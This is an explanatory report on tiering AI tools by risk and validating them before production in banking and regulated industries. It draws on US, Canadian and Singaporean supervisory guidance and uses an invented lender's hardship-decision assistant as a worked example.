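# Risk-tiered validation of AI tools before production: tiering, independent validation, stress testing and tail-risk scenarios

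## What validation before production is, and where risk tiers come from

Validation before production means gathering evidence on whether a tool is fit for a stated use, and where it is not, before anyone depends on it. Production means live use, in which the tool's outputs affect real decisions, customers, patients or systems. Organisations with hundreds of tools cannot check each one thoroughly, so many sort them into risk tiers, which set how much scrutiny each tool gets. A high-tier tool may undergo weeks of testing by people who had no part in building it, while a low-tier tool may need only a short form and a few checks.

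By the 1990s, engineers of aircraft software and industrial safety systems matched the rigour of their checks to the consequences of failure. In 2011, US bank supervisors asked banks to do something similar with their financial models. Organisations now apply the idea to AI tools, although the older rules fit these tools imperfectly.

An invented lender uses two AI tools that run on the same large language model, which it rents from an outside supplier. One is an assistant that decides hardship applications, in which borrowers who cannot keep up their repayments ask to have them lowered or paused. It decides 200,000 of these a year, and no person reviews the decisions. The serious failure is a wrongful refusal, which costs the lender $5,000 in redress to the borrower. The lender tolerates two wrongful refusals a year, or one in every 100,000 decisions. The other tool summarises transcripts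 of internal meetings, and its notes go only to staff who were in the room and can correct them.

### A model, a tool and a use

The model is the underlying system, here the rented language model. A tool is the model plus everything the lender adds to it: instructions, access to customer records, an interface and limits on what the tool may do. A use is the tool doing a particular job, for particular people, with a particular amount of authority. The lender therefore has one model, two tools and, at first, two uses. If the credit committee starts keeping the summariser's notes as its official record of lending decisions, the lender has a third, riskier use, even though the software has not changed.

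For fifteen years, the main text on this subject in US banking was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance attributed model risk to two causes. A model can contain errors, introduced anywhere from its design to the code that runs it. Even a sound model with accurate outputs can also carry high risk if people use it for something it does not suit.

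Because of that kind of misuse, validation applies to each use of a tool. Evidence that the language model writes faithful meeting notes barely helps in judging whether it can decide who qualifies for hardship relief, even though the same model does both jobs. Tools bought from a reputable supplier also need this validation. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected banks to validate "their own use" of vendor products.

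The OCC (2026) noted in a framework for its bank examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. By the same reasoning, the lender's assistant would need heavier checks than the summariser even if the assistant were much simpler software.

### Who checks what

Good developer testing can look a lot like validation. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted this testing to cover accuracy, extreme inputs and conditions outside ordinary expectations. But developers mostly check whether the tool works as they designed it, while validators check whether it is good enough for the owner's intended use. Ideally, validation is independent, meaning the validators did not build the tool and do not gain from its release.

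Monitoring begins once the tool is live and tracks whether it still performs as customers, products and conditions change. Bank supervisors treat monitoring as one part of validation, alongside reviewing the design and comparing outputs with real outcomes, so "validation" in their documents covers more than the checks before release. Auditors examine whether the validators did their work properly, generally without repeating it.

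| Role | Work | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds and tests the tool, and documents its limits | The team that builds the assistant on the rented model |
| Owner | Answers for the tool's use and performance, before and after release | The head of the hardship department |
| Validator | Checks, with evidence, whether the tool is fit for its stated use | Analysts from outside the building team and the hardship department |
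| Approver | Permits, limits or refuses live use | A risk committee |
| Auditor | Examines whether everyone else followed the process, and how well | Internal audit |

Organisations divide responsibility for validation differently. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted risk-control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use, but they let each bank decide whether to assign such responsibilities to individuals, committees or both. They also accepted that developers and users may be best placed to do some validation work, as long as an independent party reviews it critically and does some checks of its own.

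The agencies doubted that the owner's department would catch most problems by itself, even though it works with the tool every day. They observed that users are less likely to question an outcome that works to their advantage, and may take favourable results as a sign that the model is sound. The hardship department would probably notice if the assistant were granting relief to people who did not qualify, because its own figures would suffer. It would be less likely to notice a wrongful refusal, which has no immediate effect on the department.

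This is why supervisors use the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a tool changed. Standing matters because even an expert, impartial validator can achieve nothing if the tool's owner is free to ignore the findings. As one sign of influence, the agencies suggested looking for a record of cases in which validation led a bank to change a model or how it used one.

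### Why effort varies with the tool

Few people are qualified to do validation, because it requires both technical skill and familiarity with the business. Outside validators can help, but the Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out that they cost money and need time to learn a bank's data and systems. The agencies therefore wanted each bank's policies to set the order, scope and frequency of validation work.

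Tools also differ in how much harm they can do. Suppose each of the lender's two tools makes a serious mistake once in every thousand outputs. The assistant's mistakes would cause 200 wrongful refusals a year and cost the lender $1 million in redress, a hundred times what it tolerates. The summariser would occasionally produce a wrong note, which someone who attended the meeting would correct. A week of a validator's time could therefore prevent large losses from the assistant but almost none from the summariser.

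Inherent risk is the risk a tool poses in its use before controls are taken into account, and residual risk is what remains after controls, validation and monitoring. Materiality is how much depends on the tool's output, judged by the scale and purpose of its use. Bank supervisors sometimes use these terms differently. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of 2026 uses inherent risk in a narrower sense, for factors such as a model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data.

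Tiering has a drawback, because every later check depends on the tier a tool is assigned. If the lender puts a dangerous tool in a low tier, the tool will not get the tests most likely to reveal the mistake.

### From aircraft software to bank models

In aviation, the grading comes from DO-178, a document on airborne software first published in 1982. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) recounts its history. DO-178B, a complete rewrite released in December 1992, expanded the set of software levels. The level depends on the worst effect the software's misbehavior could have on the aircraft. Developers must meet the most rigorous objectives at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, and no objectives at Level E, where a failure would not affect safety.

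The current edition, DO-178C, dates from 2011. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, and 26 at Level D, which covers software whose failure would have only minor effects. Levels A and B are closer than their definitions suggest, and much of the difference is in how many objectives someone other than the author has to check. Holloway judged the standard's record to be good, but he found little or no explanation in the standard of how any given objective makes software safer. This makes it hard to work out why the approach has succeeded or whether the success will continue.

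IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic protection systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high, followed between 1998 and 2000. Engineers estimate the risk without the protection and compare it with the risk they will tolerate. The gap determines the safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, that the protection must reach, and each level has a numerical target. At level 1, a protective function that rarely has to operate must fail on fewer than one in ten of the occasions when it is needed, and at level 4 on fewer than one in 10,000. DO-178C instead grades the work that developers must do and show.

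US bank regulators adopted a looser version of the same principle. The OCC issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. Joint guidance in April 2011, which most bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, extended this to a model's whole life, including its development, use and governance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third federal bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies asked banks to match the rigour of validation to the complexity and materiality of their models. They did not define tiers or list objectives for each, so a bank that wanted tiers had to design its own.

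On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), emphasises a risk-based approach that each bank tailors to its own models and operations. This moves further towards tiering. In 2011 the agencies wanted banks to review every model at least once a year, and called it good practice to fully validate all of them at some fixed interval, which partly protected against placing a model in the wrong tier. Under the new text a bank may simply identify the models it deems immaterial, monitor them, and watch for conditions that would make them material.

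Banking and aviation also weigh harm differently. Most of the risk from the lender's assistant comes from the volume of its decisions. Judging it by the worst outcome of a single decision would miss this, because $5,000 is a small sum for a lender. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance bases materiality on a model's purpose and its exposure, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio the model affects.

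### What AI changes

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, on the ground that both are new and changing fast. The lender's assistant is both generative and agentic, and the OCC's examiner framework, released on 4 November 2026, is mainly about such systems. The OCC announced the framework in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), which is the US government's new name for AI in general. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no new requirements for banks but gives them an idea of what examiners may look at.

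Older validation methods relied on outputs that could be scored. Under the 2011 definition, a model produced a quantitative estimate, and a validator could compare forecast loan defaults with the defaults that followed. The assistant instead reads a borrower's account of losing a job, asks for documents, writes letters and grants or refuses relief, and it can go wrong in ways that nobody listed in advance. Aviation's approach is also difficult to apply here. Holloway argues that DO-178C rests on the assumption that software shown to be correct will not contribute to unsafe conditions, provided that a separate safety process has already supplied the right requirements. It is hard to see how anyone could write complete requirements for an assistant that accepts free text from the public. Language models can also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so one successful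 test is weaker evidence than it would be for a fixed formula.

A general-purpose model also has no single job to validate. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) reports that banks are hurrying to understand the risks of multi-purpose AI. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted a bank's model inventory to list separately any variation of a model that needed its own validation. One rented language model could need dozens of entries, and staff can create a new use by typing a new request, without a development project that would alert the validators.

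In 2011, the agencies expected vendors to provide evidence of how they had built and tested their products, but recognised that a bank might not get full access to the code. The bank might then have to rely more on varying the inputs to see how the outputs change, and on comparing the product with alternatives. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may also withhold the underlying data and methodology. For the lender, this means testing the assistant largely from the outside, on its own hardship cases, because the vendor's general test results cannot show how the model handles the lender's rules on relief.

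Finally, the model can change without the lender doing anything. In 2011 the agencies wanted banks to validate material changes before use and to let only approved people alter a model's code. Both are hard to do when the supplier runs the model on its own computers and updates it on its own schedule. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework lets a bank adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how quickly a tool changes and how much it relies on continuously updated outside models, and lets the bank reassess each use after a material change. That helps the lender only if the supplier announces the change or the lender can detect it.

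## How a tool is placed in a risk tier

An organisation can tier only the tools it knows about, so it starts with an inventory that lists each tool, its uses and its owner. A quick triage then identifies the tools that need a proper rating. Each of these gets a provisional tier, which someone other than the tool's owner confirms or changes.

### From inventory to confirmed tier

*Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, is one of the fullest official versions of this procedure. It comes from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers. OSFI expects them to survey their departments periodically for models, including purchased ones, and to identify those with more than negligible risk. The others can skip most later checks, but someone has to approve and track the exemptions. Each model with more than negligible risk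 gets a provisional rating and an inventory entry that lists its owner, approved uses, limitations and dependencies on other systems.

A tool can miss all of this if it does not count as a model. Suppose the lender has a third tool, a fixed list of words that flags letters in which a borrower seems to be in danger, so that trained staff can phone the same day. The Federal Reserve's 2026 definition excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. An inventory based on this definition would omit the word list, even though a missed letter could end in a death. In Canada, respondents to a consultation asked for a narrower definition, but OSFI deliberately kept its own broad and relied on the ratings to keep the effort in proportion. That seems the better choice for AI tools, because some extra form-filling is a smaller problem than leaving a tool without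 a tier.

The owner usually supplies the facts for the rating. Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian describe this practice at financial firms in *Model risk tiering*, drawing on their work as consultants, bank supervisors and heads of model risk teams. The model risk team typically sends each owner a questionnaire. Owners vouch for their answers on a "best efforts" basis, and do so again every year or whenever the model or its uses change. The team then checks that the answers are complete and reasonable. Owners and developers often ask for an indicative tier before building anything, because the tier determines how much evidence they will have to produce.

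Under E-23, a provisional rating can stand until the independent review, when reviewers may confirm or challenge it. The approver then affirms the rating as part of deciding whether the tool can go live. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed a firmer approach in draft guidelines of November 2025. Each institution would give a designated control function the final say on classification, according to Security Boulevard's *Singapore AI Risk Guidelines and Capital Resilience* (2026).

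A confirmed tier can go out of date. OSFI wants institutions to review ratings regularly, and also when a model's performance drops or its use, data or infrastructure changes materially. A change of use is probably the easiest to miss, because the software stays the same. The Federal Reserve suggests further analysis whenever a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, but that depends on someone reporting the extension. At the lender, the credit committee would have to tell the validators that it had started keeping the summariser's notes as its official record.

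### What the ratings measure

Kiritz and colleagues explain that many firms borrow their approach to tiering from credit analysis. A lender asks how likely a borrower is to default and how much it would lose if that happened. Similarly, a firm asks how likely a tool is to fail and how much harm the failure would do. Most official frameworks cover both questions but divide them up differently.

The Federal Reserve weighs a model's materiality alongside its inherent risk, a term it uses in a narrower sense. OSFI considers a model's vulnerabilities and the impact of its use. It also lists autonomy as a possible factor, which matters for a tool like the lender's assistant that grants or refuses relief by itself.

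The MAS draft used three factors to place a tool in a risk tier: impact, complexity and reliance. Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) explains impact as the effect on customers, operations and compliance. Complexity covers opaque models and problems with data, and reliance is how far critical decisions and customer outcomes depend on the tool. MAS issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agentic tools. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that the requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027 and those on life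 cycle controls a year later. Institutions therefore have a year to sort their tools into tiers before the controls that depend on those tiers take effect.

Outside finance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a simpler pair of factors in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI used to produce evidence about drugs. Model influence is the weight of the AI's evidence relative to the other evidence, and decision consequence is how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model decides which trial participants can go without inpatient monitoring after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, and it rates high on both factors. In another, a model checks how full vials of an injected drug are. An error could be serious, but the manufacturer also tests a sample of vials separately, so the model has less influence and the overall risk is medium.

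Canada's federal departments complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate administrative decisions. Each answer has a point value, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines the level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that. The levels correspond to how serious, long-lasting and reversible the effects on people are likely to be.

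| Framework | How much harm a failure could do | How likely a failure is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Exposure and purpose | Complexity, assumptions, quality of inputs | Each bank designs its own categories |
| OSFI, E-23 | Size and growth of the portfolio, business purpose, effects on customers | Complexity, autonomy, reliability of data | Each institution designs its own ratings |
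| MAS draft | Impact and reliance | Complexity | A rating before controls and another after them |
| FDA draft | Decision consequence and model influence | Not a separate factor | A level of model risk, such as medium or high |
| Canada's questionnaire | Effects on people's rights, health and finances, and whether they are reversible | Questions about the algorithm, the data and the project | Levels I to IV |

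The frameworks also differ over whose harm counts. The Federal Reserve defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. Read literally, that definition counts a wrongful refusal as a $5,000 cost to the lender, whatever happens to the borrower. Canada's questionnaire covers the effects on the person subject to the decision. If a refused borrower lost a home before the lender corrected the mistake, that loss would count heavily under Canada's questionnaire but might have little effect on a rating based on the size of the lender's portfolio.

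### Decision trees and scorecards

Firms mostly turn these factors into a tier in one of two ways. One is a decision tree, a short series of questions with two possible answers each. Kiritz and colleagues reproduce one that Mankotia and Joshi published in 2013. Its first question is whether the model measures risk, price or value. A model that does not goes straight into the low tier. For other models, the second question is whether the bank uses the model for critical decisions or for regulatory or financial reporting. If so, the model goes into the high or moderate tier, depending on how much money is at stake, and if not, into the moderate or low tier.

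Trees are easy to follow, but one badly chosen question can determine the tier. The lender's assistant reads applications and grants or refuses relief, and it does not obviously measure risk, price or value. Read literally, this tree would put it in the low tier at the first question, before anyone considered its 200,000 decisions a year. A lender with a tree written for pricing models would need to rewrite that question.

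Scorecards, which add up weighted points for each factor, are more common. The sample scorecard in Kiritz and colleagues' paper divides 100 points among materiality, regulatory exposure, complexity and operations. Operations is worth up to 10 points. A model gets 5 if it runs on software that its users manage themselves, and up to 5 more for its number of users, which is rated from 1 to 4. A user rating of 2, for example, adds 2.5 points. A total of 80 or more puts a model in tier 1, and 50 or more in tier 2.

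The sample also has override rules, which take priority over the total. One model scores only 59 but goes into tier 1 because the bank uses it in capital stress tests. The head of model risk can also add points to a score. Some firms let this person move a model only to a higher tier.

The weights and thresholds are mostly matters of judgement. Developers adjust them until the results look sensible, or fit them statistically to the firm's existing tiers, which may carry over old mistakes. As a rule of thumb, Kiritz and colleagues suggest that a tier with under about 10% of the models is probably too narrow, and that a higher tier with more than 30–40% is likely too broad. Their tiers therefore rate a model's risk relative to the firm's other models, whereas an aircraft system's software level depends on what its own failure could cause.

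Relative tiers are a reasonable way to ration validators' time. Kiritz and colleagues describe a firm that validated every model to a single high standard, and its validators fell behind and held up the business. The firm then tried to cut the workload by excluding all nonstatistical models, which caused serious problems with its supervisors. But relative tiers could mislead a firm that adopts many powerful AI tools at once. If half of the tools could do serious harm, raising the threshold until only a third are in the top tier makes the workload manageable but doesn't make any of the tools safer. Such a firm may need to hire more validators or adopt fewer tools.

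### Three tools on one scorecard

Suppose the lender uses a scorecard that rates each tool from 1 to 5 on impact, reliance and complexity. An impact of 1 means someone would correct a mistake at little cost, and 5 means a mistake could lead to a death or threaten the lender's survival. Reliance is 1 if staff would reach the same decision without the tool, and 5 if its output takes effect unchecked. Complexity is 1 if a person can read and understand all the tool's rules, and 4 for a language model. A total of 3 to 7 puts a tool in the low tier, 8 to 11 in the middle tier and 12 to 15 in the high tier.

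| Tool | Impact | Reliance | Complexity | Total | Tier by total | Tier after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship assistant | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | High | High |
| Meeting summariser | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | Low | Low |
| Word list for urgent letters | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Low | High |

The word list scores 1 for reliance because staff still read every letter themselves. Its total of 7 is the same as the summariser's, although the word list could miss a borrower in danger and the summariser could garble some meeting notes. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them is worse, because the word list then gets 5 and falls below the summariser, which gets 8. The assistant gets 80.

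An override rule solves this by putting any tool with an impact score of 5 in the high tier. This adds little work here, because validators can test a list of words quickly. Once staff know that the tool flags urgent letters, they may also read the others less carefully or stop reading them. Even if that raised the reliance score from 1 to 5, the total would reach only 11, and the word list would stay in the middle tier without the override. Kiritz and colleagues have heard of firms that faced severe regulatory and reputational consequences after failing to validate simple but very risky models rigorously.

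### What risk matrices get wrong

The best-known criticism of this kind of scoring is risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a rating in each cell. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, and it can do worse than chance when common failures tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

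A risk grid can give a lower rating to the tool with the higher expected loss. For example, suppose a grid counts a failure as likely if its yearly chance is above 50%, and as severe if it costs more than $500,000. A tool with a 65% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss has an expected loss of $65,000 a year, and the grid rates it medium because its failure is likely but not severe. A tool with a 35% yearly chance of a $400,000 loss has an expected loss of $140,000 a year, more than twice as much, but the grid rates it low because its failure is neither likely nor severe.

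Scorecards can produce the same error, because they also sort quantities into bands before combining them. Kiritz and colleagues recommend ignoring small differences in score, using only the resulting tiers, and adjusting the scorecard when its results differ from expert opinion. This reduces false precision, but two tools on either side of a threshold can still be ranked in the wrong order.

Real quantities are better where they exist. The lender can work out without a five-point scale that one serious error in every thousand decisions would cost it $1 million a year. Before testing, however, nobody knows how often a new tool will fail. The worst case is often no easier to estimate. Kiritz and colleagues report that experts who try to work out the maximum damage from a model error frequently arrive at a figure that is enormous, hard to determine or both. Crude bands are therefore hard to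 avoid in the first sorting, but estimates from testing should replace them as they become available.

### Owners who rate their own tools

A higher tier means more work and often a later launch, so owners have a reason to choose low scores. If the hardship department lowered the assistant's impact score from 4 to 3 and its reliance score from 5 to 4, the total would drop from 13 to 11, enough to move the assistant to the middle tier. The department might even believe its scores, reasoning that refused borrowers can always complain.

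Giving someone else the final say helps, as does letting reviewers raise a tier but not lower it. Asking for facts instead of opinions probably helps too. For example, asking whether a person checks each refusal before the borrower receives it leaves less room for optimism than asking how much the department relies on the tool. Canada adds some outside pressure by requiring departments to publish their assessment results.

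These measures work less well when the owner leaves something out, because the person confirming the tier mostly sees what the owner wrote. Internal auditors could sample low-tier tools, look at how staff actually use them and rate them again from scratch. Kiritz and colleagues note that supervisors increasingly expect auditors to evaluate whether the tiering process is reasonable.

Unbiased people can also disagree. Kiritz and colleagues found that respondents tend to interpret the same question differently, however carefully a firm words it. Legal categories can be just as unclear. In 2023 the German institute appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems used in business against a draft of the EU's AI Act, which imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere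 from 18% to 58%. The study measured how vague the draft was, not how often raters disagreed, but two people have little reason to agree about a system when the rule gives no clear answer.

The lender could easily measure how consistent its ratings are by having two validators rate the same 20 tools separately. If they disagree on the tier for five of the tools, the questions need rewriting before anyone relies on the results.

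### Rating before or after controls

Suppose staff in the hardship department review every refusal. If the lender counts this review in its scoring, the assistant's reliance score might fall from 5 to 2 and its total from 13 to 10, which would move it to the middle tier, where checks are lighter. Those checks might not test whether the reviewers catch wrongful refusals, even though the lender lowered the tier on the assumption that they do.

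Kiritz and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that a model can move back and forth between tiers indefinitely. If weak governance raises a model's tier, the higher tier brings more oversight, which lowers the tier at the next review. They also point out that nobody can fairly compare the residual risk of a validated model with that of an unvalidated one, whose flaws are still unknown. Most firms therefore tier by inherent risk. OSFI also wants the inherent rating to determine how much scrutiny a model gets, but it wants senior managers to see the residual risk too, so that they know how much the controls reduce risk.

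According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, the MAS draft called for both ratings. Security Boulevard adds that the residual rating had to be within the institution's risk appetite before deployment. Canada's questionnaire combines the two. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points gets a 15% deduction from its impact score, which could lower a system scoring 55% from Level III to Level II.

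It can be hard to tell whether something is a control or just part of how people use the tool. The FDA lets separate testing of the vials reduce a model's influence, and the lender's own reliance score works similarly. A cautious approach is to count only checks that do not depend on the tier and that someone has tested. The lender would then rate the assistant as if the reviewers were not there, at least until it had evidence that they catch mistakes.

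### Many uses and one supplier

A firm that uses a general-purpose model for several tasks has to decide whether to tier the model or each use. Kiritz and colleagues report that most firms give each model a single tier that takes all its uses into account, while some rate every combination of model and use separately. With a single tier, the lender would have to put the rented language model in the high tier because of the assistant, and the summariser would go through heavy checks it doesn't need. Rating each use separately avoids this, but the lender has to keep track of the uses.

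OSFI wants the inventory to list approved uses. The lender can treat any other use as new and send it through triage. When the credit committee adopts the summariser's notes as its official record, the impact score might rise from 1 to 3 and the reliance score from 2 to 4. The total would then be 11, which puts this use in the middle tier, while ordinary meeting notes stay in the low tier. This still depends on someone noticing the new use. Limits on who can use the tool, and with which records, would make unapproved uses less common and easier to spot.

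Rating each tool separately also misses risks that tools share. The lender might have 40 low-tier tools running on the same rented model, each correctly rated on its own, and one bad update from the supplier could affect them all at once. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as individually, including the risk from shared data, assumptions and methods. Some scorecards add points for models that depend on other models, but a few extra points per tool would probably leave all 40 in the low tier.

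The inventory can reveal the problem if it records dependencies. OSFI requires this and the MAS draft proposed it, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. The lender could give the rented model its own entry and rate it by everything that relies on it. The 40 tools could then stay in the low tier, while the model went into the high tier and the lender tested each of its new versions once for all 40 tools.

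## What each tier requires, and what organisations do

A confirmed tier is useful only if everyone knows what work it requires. The Federal Reserve and OSFI both want the depth of checking to match the risk, but neither publishes a list of tests for each tier. A firm can write its own list by setting out what a full validation includes, requiring all of it for the high tier, and deciding what to leave out for lower tiers.

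### What a full validation contains

In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve names three components of validation. The first, assessing conceptual soundness, examines how the developers designed and built the model, including their assumptions, choice of data and own tests. The second, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what later happened. The third, monitoring, continues after release. Validators should end up with a list of the model's errors and limitations and know which uses are appropriate.

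OSFI says reviewers may also check the quality of the data, any parts from outside suppliers, and whether people can explain the outputs well enough for the intended use. They then write up their findings and recommend to the approver whether to allow the model.

Validators have familiar ways of doing all this for a model that predicts loan defaults. They can read the formula and check that the past borrowers in the data resemble new applicants. They can test the model on loans the developers held back and on loans from a later period, comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. If the data covered only home loans, they can rule out using the model for car loans.

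Hardly any of this works directly on the hardship assistant, so each part of the validation needs a substitute. The lender cannot inspect the rented language model or its training data, and later events do not reliably show whether a refusal was right.

| Part of validation | Model that predicts defaults | Assistant built on a rented language model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Read the formula and question its assumptions | Examine the instructions and permissions the lender wrote, vary the inputs, and compare the assistant with alternatives |
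| Data | Check the data behind the formula | Check the records and policy documents the assistant reads, and the test cases |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare predicted defaults with actual ones | Compare its decisions with those of experienced staff on the same cases |
| Limits of use | Rule out kinds of loan missing from the data | State which cases it may decide, and test whether it passes on the rest |

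### Checking a language model from the outside

The Federal Reserve accepts that studying a model's theory is not always practical. It suggests comparing the model with others or using measures of interpretability, meaning how well people can tell why a model gave a particular output. The lender can also examine everything it designed itself. Suppose its policy lets borrowers pause repayments during parental leave, but the assistant's instructions mention only illness and job loss. A validator could find the omission by comparing the two documents before running any tests.

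Validators can then change one detail of an application at a time. The decision should sometimes change when the borrower's income is doubled, but never when only the name is changed. They can also give the same applications to a second language model and to staff using the old paper checklist, and look closely wherever the answers differ. These tests will show whether the decisions depend on the facts that count under the lender's policy, though they won't explain how the model works.

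The lender cannot examine the supplier's training data, but the assistant also relies on data that the lender provides. OSFI expects the data behind a model to be accurate, representative, traceable and up to date, and the lender could hold its own records to the same standard. If the assistant looks up last year's relief policy, it will make wrong decisions however good the language model is.

Test cases need similar care. MAS's 2024 review of bank practice, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, found that the more advanced banks built test sets for their own uses. At the time, most banks used generative AI only to help staff. A model that summarises general text well may do worse on customers' complaints, which mention the bank's own services and do not appear in public data.

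These banks also tested at several levels. They mostly relied on public benchmarks and published results to assess the language model by itself, then tried it on their own tasks, such as finding information in the bank's files, and finally tested the whole system end to end. At the lender, only an end-to-end test would catch an assistant that reaches the right decision but sends the borrower the wrong letter.

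Outcomes analysis is the hardest part to replace. As *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* explains, banks may have no reliable answers to compare a generative tool's outputs with, and text varies too much for anyone to foresee every input. The lender could create its own answers by having two experienced hardship officers separately decide the same 500 past applications. If they disagree on 40 (8%), the policy is probably unclear in those cases, so a mismatch with the assistant is weak evidence of a mistake. The other 460 make a fairer test. Validators should run each case several times, because the assistant may not give the same answer twice.

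A test of this size would reveal common mistakes but could not show that the assistant wrongly refuses only one application in 100,000. Complaints after release would reveal some wrongful refusals, but not those where the borrower gives up without complaining. To find those, staff would have to reassess a random sample of refused applications.

Validators also need to test the limits of use, because documenting a limit does not ensure that the tool follows it. The lender might allow the assistant to decide personal loan applications, but require it to pass to a person any letter that mentions a death or domestic violence. Validators can send it such letters, including some that only hint at the problem, and count how many it passes on.

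Some banks in the MAS review trialled selected high-materiality tools on a small amount of live data or with a few users. Some also tested unlikely but plausible cases in the live system. Before release, they checked that human oversight and backup arrangements were in place, and a few banks had kill switches for their most critical AI. A kill switch would help the lender only if it had staff ready to take over the nearly 550 applications the assistant handles each day.

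### What drops out at lower tiers

The lender could set its requirements as follows. The summariser is an example of both lower tiers because its notes are low-tier in ordinary meetings and middle-tier when the credit committee keeps them as its official record.

| Requirement | High: hardship assistant | Middle: official committee record | Low: ordinary meeting notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Validators examine instructions, data access and permissions, and compare alternatives | A reviewer reads the developers' account and questions weak points | The owner describes the tool on a short form |
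| Data | Validators check customer records, policy documents and test cases | A reviewer checks a sample of transcripts | The owner confirms which records the tool can read |
| Outcomes | Hundreds of cases that experts have decided, with repeated runs and stress tests | Notes from about 30 meetings, compared with recordings | The developers try a few examples |
| Limits of use | Validators test whether the limits hold | A reviewer spot-checks them | The form lists them |
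| Live trial | A person checks every decision for some weeks | The committee secretary checks every note for a month | None |
| Reviewer | Independent validators | A developer from another team | The staff who run the triage |
| Approver | Risk committee | Head of model risk | Owner |
| Next check | Every year, and after any material change | Every two years, and after any material change | When the use changes |

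The choice of reviewer for the middle tier follows a practice described in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*. Some lower-risk AI went through peer review, usually by people such as another development team in the same unit. These reviewers were not independent, but MAS thought their review still provided some challenge and helped check that developers had followed the bank's standards.

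Several rows concern governance more than testing. OSFI wants the rating to determine who can approve a model, how much documentation it needs and how soon the rating is reviewed. The rating can also affect what the model may do. If a review finds weaknesses in a high-risk model, the institution might narrow the model's scope, add safeguards or choose a different method.

The tier determines how confident the lender needs to be in a tool, but the work needed to reach that confidence depends on the tool. Even a high-tier tool can be quick to validate. Validators can read the whole word list for urgent letters in minutes and run it on a few thousand old letters in an afternoon.

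The simplest requirements are worth keeping in every tier. If a short form records the summariser's owner, its approved use and the people it affects, the lender can compare that record with how staff actually use the tool, and may notice when they start using a low-tier tool for more serious work. The form won't reveal many faults in the summariser itself.

Deciding when to revalidate is harder for rented models. Banks in the MAS review treated a new model architecture or training technique as a reason for in-depth revalidation, while retraining on more recent data might need only a performance check. A bank that rents its model often can't tell which has happened. Most of the banks had arranged for suppliers to notify them of new versions, but a supplier might not mention a change it considers immaterial. Some banks responded by requiring notification in their contracts. The lender could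 also rerun a fixed set of applications every week and investigate if the decisions change.

### The banking rules in December 2026

Bank supervisors in the United States, Canada and Singapore all tell firms to match their checks to the risk. They differ on which tools this applies to and how firmly they insist on it.

| | SR 26-2, United States | E-23, Canada | MAS guidelines, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
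| Status | Issued 17 April 2026 | Takes effect 1 May 2027 | Issued 7 October 2026, with phases starting in October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Firms | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated financial institutions | All financial institutions |
| Generative and agentic AI | Excluded | Within a broad definition of a model | Included |
| Lowest-risk tools | The bank may simply identify and monitor them | The institution may exempt them, if someone approves and tracks the exemption | Each firm adapts the guidelines to its own risks |

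The US text is the least demanding. The Federal Reserve states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of model risk. A bank can therefore skip a step without consequences, unless its overall approach is weak enough to be unsafe.

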